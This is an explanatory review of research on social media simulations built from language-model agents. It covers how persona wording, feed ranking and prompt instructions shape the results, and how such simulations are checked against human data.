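The platform has 500 users with personas based on respondents to the American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters. In each of 10,000 steps, the program activates one random user, which runs on GPT-4o-mini. The user sees ten posts and ten random news headlines. It can reshare a post or write one about a headline, and it can follow other users. Each user acts about 20 times in a run.

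Three problems familiar from real platforms appeared in the five runs:

- **Segregation.** The researchers used the E–I index, the number of links between groups minus the number within them, divided by the total. It runs from −1 (no links between groups) to 1 (only links between groups). The average was −0.84, which means that only 8 per cent of follow links crossed political lines.
- **Unequal attention.** The top tenth of users had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90 per cent of all reshares. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one user has everything, was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reshares.
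- **An advantage for strong partisans.** Users with stronger party feelings had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11) and reshares (0.09). The sociologist Christopher Bail calls the resulting distortion the social media prism, because politics looks more extreme on the platform than it is.

The correlation between partisanship and follower numbers is very weak. A correlation of 0.11 means that partisanship accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation, and in one of the five runs the correlation was only 0.01.

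Larooij and Törnberg emphasise that these problems arose without a recommendation algorithm, but the platform they describe has a simple one. Five of the ten posts in the standard feed come from followed accounts. The other five come from strangers, and the program favours posts that many users have reshared. One of the remedies they tested was removing this engagement ranking.

### Six remedies

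The researchers tried six changes to the platform, each in five runs. The first four affect only the five posts from strangers. The numbers are averages over the runs:

| Change | How it works | Followers of the most followed user | Highest number of reshares | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Strangers' posts chosen by reshares | 203 | 243 | – |
| Chronological feed | Newest strangers' posts first | 56 | 57 | Attention much more equal; partisans gain a larger advantage |
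| Downplay popular posts | Favours posts with few reshares | 132 | 121 | Attention somewhat more equal |
| Boost the other side | Favours posts by political opponents | 188 | 181 | Little change |
| Bridging | Favours posts that a classifier rates as empathetic and well reasoned | 168 | 180 | Slightly less segregation; smaller partisan advantage; attention slightly less equal |
| Hide numbers | No follower or reshare counts | 190 | 169 | More following and resharing, otherwise little change |
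| Hide biographies | No biography when deciding whom to follow | 192 | 200 | Little change |

The chronological feed had the largest effect. It lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reshares, because popular posts no longer got extra exposure for being popular. So a good part of the inequality came from ranking by popularity, which the standard feed supposedly lacked. But segregation did not fall, which supports the claim that it doesn't depend on this ranking.

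The main side effect was a larger advantage for strong partisans. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts stand out more among the neutral ones in an unfiltered feed. The reason may instead be statistical. In the standard feed, a few accounts with lucky early posts collect most of the followers, which obscures the influence of any other trait. When the feed no longer amplifies early luck, the correlation between partisanship and follower count can rise even if partisans gain few followers.

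Larooij and Törnberg note another drawback of chronological feeds, which is that people tend to use them less. The simulation can't reproduce this because its users did something in almost every turn, whereas a bored person can close the app. They reshared in 53.9 per cent of their turns with the chronological feed and 52.5 per cent without it, and in nearly all other turns they wrote a post.

Bridging reduced segregation the most, but the E–I index only rose from −0.84 to −0.74, meaning that the share of links across political lines grew from 8 to 13 per cent. One of the five runs without any intervention also reached −0.74, so the improvement is small compared with the differences between runs. Showing agents more posts from opponents had almost no effect, because they kept resharing posts from their own side. The researchers compare this with evidence from humans, such as *Exposure to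 opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018) by Bail and colleagues.

### What the researchers conclude, and the objections

Larooij and Törnberg explain the results by a feedback loop. A reshare introduces new users to whoever wrote the post, and some of them become followers, who then see and reshare more of that person's posts. If users reshare posts that stir their emotions and suit their political side, they also come to follow people who write such posts. The researchers infer that the problems may lie in the basic structure of social media, in which case adjusting the feed would not be enough. Because they tested the remedies in an unusually strong form, they treat the effects as upper limits for a real platform. They caution that their findings are a starting point rather than a definite conclusion.

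Calling the effects upper limits assumes that agents respond to a changed feed at least as much as people do. If the personas make agents more loyal to their party than people are, a remedy that fails in the simulation could still work on a real platform. Even in its strong form, the experiment also left the half of each feed that came from followed accounts unchanged.

A single platform design also cannot show that the structure causes the segregation. Every version lets users reshare posts and follow their authors, so no run tests what happens without this loop. A useful variant would let users follow accounts but show them no reshares. If the network stayed just as segregated, the loop could not be the main cause, and the next step would be to examine the personas.

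### How the wording of personas divides the network

*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) is the most direct test of that suspicion. Törnberg also co-wrote the earlier study, and the new one uses the same platform and survey, changing only the text of the personas.

The original method turns survey answers into direct statements in each agent's persona. The persona describes the agent as hating a party or politician if the respondent rated them 10 or lower on a scale from 0 to 100, and as loving them if the rating was 90 or higher. It also includes the respondent's party and 2020 vote. Michailidis and colleagues removed these three kinds of statement one after another. The agents kept their age, income, religion and interests, the issues they considered important, and a general description such as "slightly liberal".

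Before each run, the agents answered questions about both parties, which makes this the one study here that measures hostility directly. The network then developed over 5,000 steps with 500 agents, in ten runs per version. The main results below come from GPT-4o-mini and the feed that boosts the other side:

| Persona | Gap between feelings for own and other party | Judgements of the other party's members | Follow links across parties |
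|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 15 points larger than in the survey | Hypocritical, selfish and mean | Almost none |
| Without love and hate | Matches the survey | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Also without party | Smaller than in the survey | Less one-sided | Many more; Republicans close to real Twitter data |
| Also without past vote | Smaller still | Less one-sided | Democrats also close to real Twitter data |

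With complete personas, every Democratic agent called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican agents said the same of Democrats. They did so before seeing any posts, so the platform could not have caused it. The pattern held with three other models, including GPT-5.4 mini, and with a chronological feed.

The network stayed segregated when the researchers removed the partisan statements only from the agents' public biographies, which other agents see before following someone. Hiding the biographies had also had little effect in the earlier test. The division therefore depends mainly on what an agent's own prompt tells it about itself.

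Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem is salience, meaning how much a fact stands out. In a survey, people state their party even if they hardly ever think about it. In a persona, that answer becomes an instruction the model receives before every decision. To test whether more varied personas would help, the researchers told half of the agents "You love soccer" and the other half "You hate soccer". Political segregation didn't change. As the researchers removed political statements, agents increasingly divided over soccer, but never as strongly as over politics.

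### How much this explains

The wording of the personas explains much of the segregation in *Can We Fix Social Media?*. Removing a few sentences from the personas, with the platform unchanged, had a much larger effect on segregation than any of the six remedies, and it also shrank the advantage of strong partisans. The wording probably also explains why showing agents more posts from opponents failed, since an agent whose prompt says that it hates the other party has little reason to reshare that party's posts.

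The persona study didn't measure the unequal distribution of followers. The chronological feed reduced that inequality sharply without any change to the personas, so the ranking is a better explanation for it than the personas are. It's also unclear how the six remedies would perform with toned-down personas. Bridging might have a much larger effect among agents that don't start out hating each other, or it might do nothing because little segregation is left to remove.

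However, deleting statements doesn't produce correct personas, because some voters do hate the other party and party membership does influence whom people follow. No version matched all the human data. The one that matched the survey on feelings still had a badly segregated network, and in the one with realistic follow links, the agents' feelings were too mild. The Twitter data are also an imperfect standard, since one source covers users who followed politicians in 2012 and the other covers American state legislators. Among the legislators, 21.5 per cent of links crossed party lines, an E–I index of −0.57, so even the realistic target is far from an evenly mixed network.

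The finding applies less directly to the other experiments. Piao and colleagues gave their agents no party label or list of hated politicians, but a single opinion was all the agents knew about themselves, which may be an even stronger case of the same problem. Agents that also cared about work, family and soccer might not have divided so cleanly, although the soccer test suggests that adding such details has little effect while the political statement remains. In the OASIS dilemma, the assigned cautious view could have similarly acted as a standing instruction.

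Other details of the set-up can affect the results. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) warns that many agents may end up in different clusters from one run to the next, or that a group may treat outsiders differently after a slight change in the program. According to Michailidis and colleagues, in one of its experiments the rate of cooperation changed by up to 76 percentage points depending on whether personas were written as prose or as a bullet list. In another, a larger recommended feed could strengthen echo chambers, but changing the length of the agents' memory did not.

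### The mix of personalities

*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* varies the average level of five personality traits in the population and how much agents differ in them. Its 991 runs, each with 100 agents, cover six political topics and six language models. It measures both the spread of opinions and segregation.

In populations with varied personalities, opinions differed more, but agents interacted more across political lines. Agents with similar personalities mostly agreed with one another and rarely encountered a different view. The varied populations would therefore seem more polarized if only the spread of opinions were measured, but less polarized if only segregation were.

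Part of this contrast may again be due simply to the sizes of the groups. If 90 per cent of agents are on one side, 18 per cent of random meetings are between agents on opposite sides, compared with 50 per cent when the sides are equal. Unless the measure corrects for this, a population that mostly agrees will look segregated even if its members avoid nobody. The feed adds to the effect, because its ranking formula favours posts by authors with similar opinions.

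The traits also interacted, with greater openness to new experiences increasing polarization among disagreeable agents and reducing it among agreeable ones. The pattern appeared in more than one family of models, although a few runs largely determined the estimate for the main model. This interaction could explain why simulations that vary one trait at a time get different results, but not the segregation in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, where changing the political wording was enough to reduce it.

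The same runs tested whether divided populations are worse at estimating quantities and pooling information. None of the polarization measures predicted poorer results, and populations with more interaction across political lines were more accurate. But the populations also differed in personality, so this correlation doesn't show that mixing the camps in a feed would make a group more accurate.

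### Promoting news in the feed

A feed experiment can avoid some of the problems with partisan personas by leaving politics out of the personas. The agents in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* have only a name, age, gender and education. The study, which runs on OASIS with GPT-4o-mini, measures how often agents react to posts from reliable news outlets. It shows how a change to the feed can affect this simpler outcome, but it doesn't measure polarization in any of the three senses.

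Each agent received 40 real posts in each of 20 steps. In three of the four treatments, two of these were replaced by news posts: at random positions, at random positions but under the name of a celebrity, or in the first and third places. The fourth treatment added four news posts at random positions. The table gives the statistical model's estimates:

| Feed | Reactions to news per step | News as a share of all reactions |
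|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.03 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts | 0.23 | 7.6% |
| Four news posts | 0.36 | 12.0% |
| Two, attributed to celebrities | 0.35 | 15.0% |
| Two, near the top | 1.62 | 40.8% |

The researchers compared the effect of the added posts with the results of a field experiment by Yu and colleagues (2024), in which people saw more news. The effects went in the same direction and were similar in size for each extra percentage point of news in the feed. But the field experiment measured news watching, while the simulation counted likes, comments, reshares and follows.

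The comparison doesn't cover position, the change with by far the largest effect. The agents also averaged 1.62 reactions to two news posts per step, which is very high for users who are supposed to scroll past most of what they see. The result may be reason enough for a platform to test position on real users, but it shouldn't expect a gain as large as the simulated one.

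## Checking a simulation against human data

The test of news promotion at the end of the previous section is unusual, because the researchers could compare its results with a field experiment on people. Most published simulations face an easier check or none at all. From weakest to strongest, the usual checks are:

| Check | What the researcher compares | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | The agents' posts and actions with someone's idea of how people behave | Agents that write well but share the wrong posts |
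| Averages | Mean numbers of posts, comments or shares | Agents that are all alike |
| Variety | How much behaviour differs between users and between posts | Realistic users linked in unrealistic ways |
| Structure on unseen data | Networks and cascades from a period that played no part in the set-up | Agents that react wrongly when the platform changes |
| Effects | The result of a change with its result in a human experiment | Wrong reactions to other kinds of change |

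A simulation can pass a strong check and fail a weaker one. For example, it might correctly predict which of two feeds spreads more news but get the averages wrong. Larooij and Törnberg expect a check that fits the study's purpose, evidence from people and not just a plausible impression, and results from more than one run.

### Plausible output

In March 2025, Larooij and Törnberg searched for papers in which language-model agents interact and are supposed to behave like people. Of the 35 they found, 22 relied mainly on subjective checks, including 15 that used no other kind.

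In some of these papers, the researchers or paid crowdworkers judged whether the agents were believable. In others, a language model did, which is circular because models tend to rate their own kind of output more highly. Many papers instead reported that the agents showed a familiar pattern, such as echo chambers, but the model may have learned that pattern from published studies.

Believability is weak evidence because untrained readers are bad at recognising machine-written text. Statistical comparisons usually show clear differences that readers miss, and the agents' posts are longer, more polite and more articulate than people's. Even a perfect imitation of writing style would reveal little about spread. For a study of feed ranking, Larooij and Törnberg would prefer a comparison of how people share, respond to exposure or form new ties.

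Most of the 35 papers reported a single run. Larooij and Törnberg link this to cost, using the example of a simulation with 100 agents and 100,000 calls to the model. At OpenAI's lowest prices in June 2025, one run would cost $5. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, with ten repeats, would take 1,000 runs and cost $5,000. With the larger GPT-4.1, a run would cost $100. They put the full test with that model at half a million dollars, but 1,000 runs at $100 come to $100,000. These prices may explain why researchers skip a full test of their settings, but they don't explain single runs, because ten repeats with the cheaper model would cost $50.

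One person classified all the papers. The search predates much of the work described in earlier sections, so the counts describe the early years of the field.

### Averages and variety

A later review, *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), covers fewer papers but looks more closely at what they compared. It includes 21 studies from 2023 to 2025 that had appeared at leading conferences or attracted many citations. Fourteen compared their agents with an external standard, which in two cases was earlier literature rather than a dataset. All 14 checked averages, and Wu and colleagues counted seven matches, five partial matches and two mismatches.

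Only nine of the 14 also checked variety. Seven, including OASIS, found less variety among agents than among people, and none of the nine claimed that agents matched people.

A simulation can match human users on average and still get the spread of a post wrong. In a threshold model, each user shares a post once a certain number of others have shared it. If 100 users have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the user with 0 shares first, which is enough for the user with 1, and eventually everyone shares the post. If half the users instead have a threshold of 49 and the other half 50, the average is still 49.5, but nobody shares the post because everyone needs at least 49 others to share it first.

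Wu and colleagues illustrate the same gap with a game in which each player picks a number and tries to come closest to two-thirds of the average choice. GPT-4 favoured 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but it picked other numbers much less often than people did. Wu and colleagues attribute this to training, which rewards a model for predicting common expressions and pushes it towards an "average persona".

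Too little variety can also distort the relations between traits and opinions. Argyle and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3, given the backgrounds of real survey respondents, reproduced many links between demographics, attitudes and voting. Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that ChatGPT's answers came close to the average opinions in an American election survey but varied much less. When they used ChatGPT's answers to estimate how one factor relates to another, the estimates often differed from those based on real answers and sometimes had the opposite sign. The same prompt also gave different distributions of answers at different times, so a simulation that passed a check one month could fail it the next.

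Anthis and colleagues argued in 2025 that simulations are a promising research method because they avoid many of the practical obstacles to collecting data from people. According to Wu and colleagues, this argument depends, among other things, on researchers dealing with the models' biases and lack of diversity. Larooij and Törnberg are more sceptical, but they too think simulations can be useful for trying out ideas early in a project.

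Wu and colleagues propose a compromise for cases where the agents' average is right but their variety is too low. A researcher may still describe broad patterns in the group, but should be careful with exact proportions and avoid interpreting what single agents did. Eighteen of the 21 studies kept to broad patterns. The rule is sensible for many questions, but it can fail for cascades. In the threshold example, low variety changes even the broadest result, whether the post spreads.

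### Agents that recognise the experiment

Agents can also behave in a familiar way because the prompt tells them to, or because the model knows what result the researcher expects. *The PIMMUR Principles*, in its revision of September 2026, measures how common these problems are. It covers 576 studies from 350 papers and takes its name from six requirements. The table gives the percentage of studies that met each one, leaving out studies that didn't report enough to tell. The last column covers the 31 studies of information diffusion and misinformation:

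| Requirement | Meaning | All studies | Information diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds | 85.4% | 89.3% |
| Interaction | Agents react to one another, not to figures made up by the researcher | 92.6% | 100% |
| Memory | Agents keep what they have learned between rounds | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't dictate the behaviour under study | 46.7% | 34.6% |
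| Unawareness | Most models can't work out what the study tests | 37.7% | 30.8% |
| Realism | The study compares its results with human data | 36.1% | 69.0% |

Of the studies, 91.1 per cent broke at least one of the six requirements, and only 14 clearly met them all. Studies of information diffusion did better than most at using human data but worse at keeping the expected result out of the prompt.

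To test unawareness, the researchers gave each study's instructions to six current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what the simulation was about. The models answered correctly in 65.2 per cent of cases overall and in about 73 per cent of those on information diffusion. In a pilot with 39 papers, older models answered correctly in 50.8 per cent of cases. The researchers infer that more capable models make the problem worse. This is plausible, but the pilot used a different set of papers, so part of the rise may have another cause.

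A model's ability to name an experiment when asked may not affect how it behaves during a run, but in at least one case this knowledge apparently did. The researchers repeated a simulation of balance theory, which holds that people tend to befriend the enemies of their enemies. When the prompt listed who liked whom, 60.7 per cent of the groups of three ended up balanced, and agents often cited the theory in their reasoning. When agents had to work out these relations from conversation, the figure fell to 34.4 per cent.

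The figures for minimal control are less certain, because language models classified the studies. Gemini 3.7 Flash classified 73 per cent of them as free of steering, and GPT-5.6 Terra only 28 per cent. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models' agreement with human judges was moderate on average. The models also tended to count ordinary personality traits as steering, whereas the human judges did not.

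Repeating published experiments gives more direct evidence. In one simulation of fake news, two agents start with a false story and the others meet at random, discuss it and decide whether they believe it. The original prompt included an instruction to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the average share of agents who believed the story fell from 56.1 to 32.8 per cent, and many agents asked for independent verification before accepting a claim.

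In another experiment, researchers originally instructed 15 agents to pass a message down a chain as accurately as possible. When the researchers deleted the accuracy instruction, the message changed faster, and its drift was statistically indistinguishable from the drift when agents were told to be as inaccurate as possible.

These repeats show that the published results depended on a sentence in the prompt. The researchers didn't compare either version with people, so the repeats don't show that the new results are closer to human behavior. People have confirmation bias, so the version without the instruction may be less realistic. But a simulation whose prompt includes such an instruction can't support the claim that the bias *emerged* among the agents.

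The requirement that agents interact also needs care in simulations of social media. When the researchers replaced a prompt listing other agents' votes with a round-table discussion, the herd effect shrank. But real platforms show people counts of likes and shares, so a study of how users react to these counts has to include them in the prompt and take them from what the agents did.

### A technology forum, simulated thirty times

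Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, avoided several of these weaknesses. They ran 30 simulations of the technology section of Voat, a site similar to Reddit, each covering 30 days, and compared them with 30 separate months of real activity. The agents ran on an uncensored version of Mistral 24B, because the output of ordinary models is too polite for a forum where users often insult one another.

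The researchers calibrated the simulation on ten other months from the same forum, which they used to set the number of users, how quickly users joined and left, and how often they posted and replied. They chose the personas more roughly, picking four right-wing political types to suit the forum's reputation and setting the proportions by judgement. Agents had no memory, and when they opened a thread they saw at most three earlier items.

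The table compares simulated months with the real months kept for testing:

| Measure | Simulation | Real forum | Part of the calibration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users per month | 610 | 591 | Yes |
| New threads per month | 593 | 569 | Yes |
| Active users per day | 37.3 | 32.7 | Yes |
| Comments per month | 904 | 733 | Yes |
| Threads started by the most active 1% of users | 5.1% | 30.4% | No |
| Share of connected users who belong to the core | 19.6% | 5.1% | No |
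| Linked pairs that interacted repeatedly | 5.9% | 8.7% | No |
| Toxicity of opening posts (0 to 1) | 0.116 | 0.031 | No |

The simulation matched the real forum in the first three rows, which all describe quantities the researchers had calibrated. This shows that the calibration carried over to other months, but little about the agents. The standard for a match was also lenient, because the 99 per cent confidence intervals only had to overlap. The interval for real users ran from 505 to 677, so any simulated average between about 490 and 690 would have passed. Tomašević and colleagues themselves describe the result as agreement on a coarse scale.

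The simulation did badly on measures it was not calibrated to match. The real forum had a small core of very active users who kept interacting with one another. The simulated core was more loosely linked and made up nearly four times as large a share of the connected users. The researchers suspect this was because agents could take no more than ten actions per round and had no memory, which left them no reason to seek out earlier partners. A simulation of how information spreads on the simulated network would lack the hubs through which many real posts travel.

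An average can hide errors in opposite directions, as it did for toxicity. Simulated posts and comments were about 20 per cent more toxic than real ones overall, but the opening posts were nearly four times as toxic as real ones, while the comments were about 15 per cent less toxic. On the real forum, people mostly shared a link neutrally and then quarrelled in the comments, whereas the agents often started the quarrel in the opening post. In a separate ten-day test, neutral personas cut average toxicity by 47 per cent, so the level depends heavily on how the researcher describes the agents.

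In the comparison of topics, the researchers found a similar topic on the real forum for 99.6 per cent of the simulated ones. A close match was to be expected, because they had given the agents a list of technology interests and 1,000 links from the same forum. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the real forum's topics the agents discussed. A simulated month had about 24 topics, while a sample of 10,000 real threads had 140.

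### Telegram during a war

Voat's technology section was fairly easy to simulate because it was small and had short threads. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) chose a harder case and also included simple baselines. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, posted between March and August 2025. A fifth of the messages were about Israel's conflicts with Gaza and Iran. On Telegram, a channel broadcasts to its subscribers, and other channels can forward its messages, so each agent represents a channel rather than a person.

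The researchers set up the agents with data from March to May and kept June to August for testing. The test period included the war between Iran and Israel that began on 13 June. The agents ran on Qwen2.5 72B, a model from 2024, so its training data could not have included the war.

The simulation has 100 agents. Each gets its channel's description, eight of the channel's old posts as examples of style, and the channel's usual posting hours and rate. The program replays the real messages of twenty official and state-media channels at their original times instead of simulating those channels. News of the war reaches the agents through these messages. The prompts contain no mention that a war has begun and no instruction to post more.

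The researchers found it almost impossible to control the forwarding rate through the prompt. Small changes in wording moved it between 2 and 24 per cent of messages, while the real rate was about 10 per cent. They therefore set the number of forwards according to each channel's past behaviour and let the model choose which messages to forward.

They compared the simulation with two baselines that use no language model. In the static baseline, each channel posts at its usual rate and reuses its old posts. The reactive baseline does the same but speeds up when the official channels post more, so that four times as many official messages double the rate. The table covers June to August:

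| Measure | TeleTwin | Reactive baseline | Static baseline | Real channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with real daily posts about the conflict | 0.86 | 0.64 | −0.08 | 1 |
| Posts about the conflict on 13 June, relative to the week before | 2.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.0 times | 10.6 times |
| Share of messages about the conflict | 52.1% | 22.1% | 22.5% | 26.7% |
| Cascades that reached four or more channels | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
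| Largest cascade, in channels | 12 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Overlap with real forwarding links (0 to 1) | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1 |
| How well a classifier detects the posts (0.5 is guessing) | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.5 |

TeleTwin followed the daily rise and fall of attention best. This is a success on unseen data, since the agents turned to the war on their own after reading the news. But the comparison somewhat favours TeleTwin, because the baselines reuse old posts. However fast they post, their share of posts about the conflict can't rise when a war starts. A fairer baseline would also raise that share whenever the official channels wrote more about the conflict. It would need no language model and might come close to TeleTwin's 0.86.

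The agents' reaction was far too small. On 13 June, real channels posted more than ten times as much about the conflict as in the week before, while the agents posted only about twice as much. One reason is that the agents wrote about the conflict too often on ordinary days, which left less room for an increase.

Large cascades were about three times as common in the simulation as in reality. Antonakaki and Ioannidis explain that agents choose messages by their content and tend to settle on the same few, whereas real channels mostly forward messages from their usual sources. Attention was too concentrated in this simulation but too evenly spread in the forum simulation, so no general correction could fix both.

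TeleTwin's simulated ranking of the channels by incoming links had a correlation of 0.84 with the real ranking, while the baselines reached 0.91 and 0.92. Antonakaki and Ioannidis report these figures, but they don't support the claim in their summary that TeleTwin identifies the network's hubs and the baselines cannot.

The researchers disclosed that they had found the agents' excessive focus on the conflict by looking at results from the held-out test period. They then changed the style examples to reflect each channel's normal mix of topics, and tested the change on data from May. From 1 to 24 June, the new version reduced the share of posts about the conflict from 64 to 55 per cent, compared with 38 per cent in reality, but the jump on 13 June grew from 2.2 to 3.0 times. The results in the table above are still a clean test because they come from the earlier version, whereas the researchers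 had used the test data to decide what to change in the new one. They also ran each version only once, but ran the baselines three times.

### Reproducing a measured effect

A war changes many things at once, so it can't show whether agents would react correctly to a new feed or a warning label. To test that, a researcher has to repeat a human experiment with agents.

Few such comparisons exist for social media. The study of news promotion agrees with the field experiment by Yu and colleagues, which is encouraging for a platform that wants to know whether adding news to the feed has any effect. But the agreement covers the least surprising of the study's results and isn't evidence for the largest one, which came from moving news to the top of the feed.

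A simulation can also be right about one treatment and wrong about its opposite. In OASIS, agents reacted to a first like much as people did, but their reaction to a first dislike differed from people's. One matching effect is therefore weak evidence. If the direction of each effect were picked at random, a simulation would get one effect right half the time and all of five independent effects right once in 32 attempts, on average. The treatments tested should include some that had no effect on people, because agents that respond to everything would otherwise pass.

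Network structure offers another test of this kind, and *Bias Cascade* (2026) reports that its agents failed it. Their knowledge was sound, but they reversed the effect of clustering. A random network produced 7 new adopters and a clustered one produced 4, whereas among people the clustered network produces more. If this result held up, it would mean that checking what agents know doesn't reveal how a group of them will behave.

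The evidence for the reversal is slight, however, because it comes from one run. If each of the 11 adopters had been equally likely to appear in either network, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 4 would occur by chance more than half the time. Adopters also influence one another, which makes chance differences between runs larger. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's simulations, a belief spread further in the clustered network, as it does among people. Thirty runs per network, like those of the forum study, would show much more reliably whether the reversal is real.

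### Questions to ask about a published simulation

- Does the check fit the claim? Many of the papers that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed tested whether agents were believable and then drew conclusions about how groups behave.
- How many times did the researchers run it? With a single run, a difference like the 7 and 4 adopters in *Bias Cascade* may be chance.
- Did they compare variety as well as averages? The forum's overall toxicity was only 20 per cent too high, although its opening posts were nearly four times too toxic.
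- Which of the matching numbers did they set in advance? The simulated forum had the right number of users because the researchers had calibrated it, and it had the wrong core.
- When did they first look at the test data? After Antonakaki and Ioannidis had found the topic problem there, the same months could no longer give their improved version a clean test.
- Did a simple rule get the same information? TeleTwin's agents could read about the war and change the subject, while its baselines could only repeat old posts.
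- Would the result survive without the instructions that suggest it? Belief in a false story fell from 56 to 33 per cent when one sentence about confirmation bias disappeared from the prompt.
- Could the model know the expected result? Current models recognised the purpose of about two-thirds of the studies from the instructions alone.
- If the study recommends a change to a platform, has the simulation reproduced the effect of a similar change on people? The news study had human data for adding news to the feed, but not for moving it to the top.
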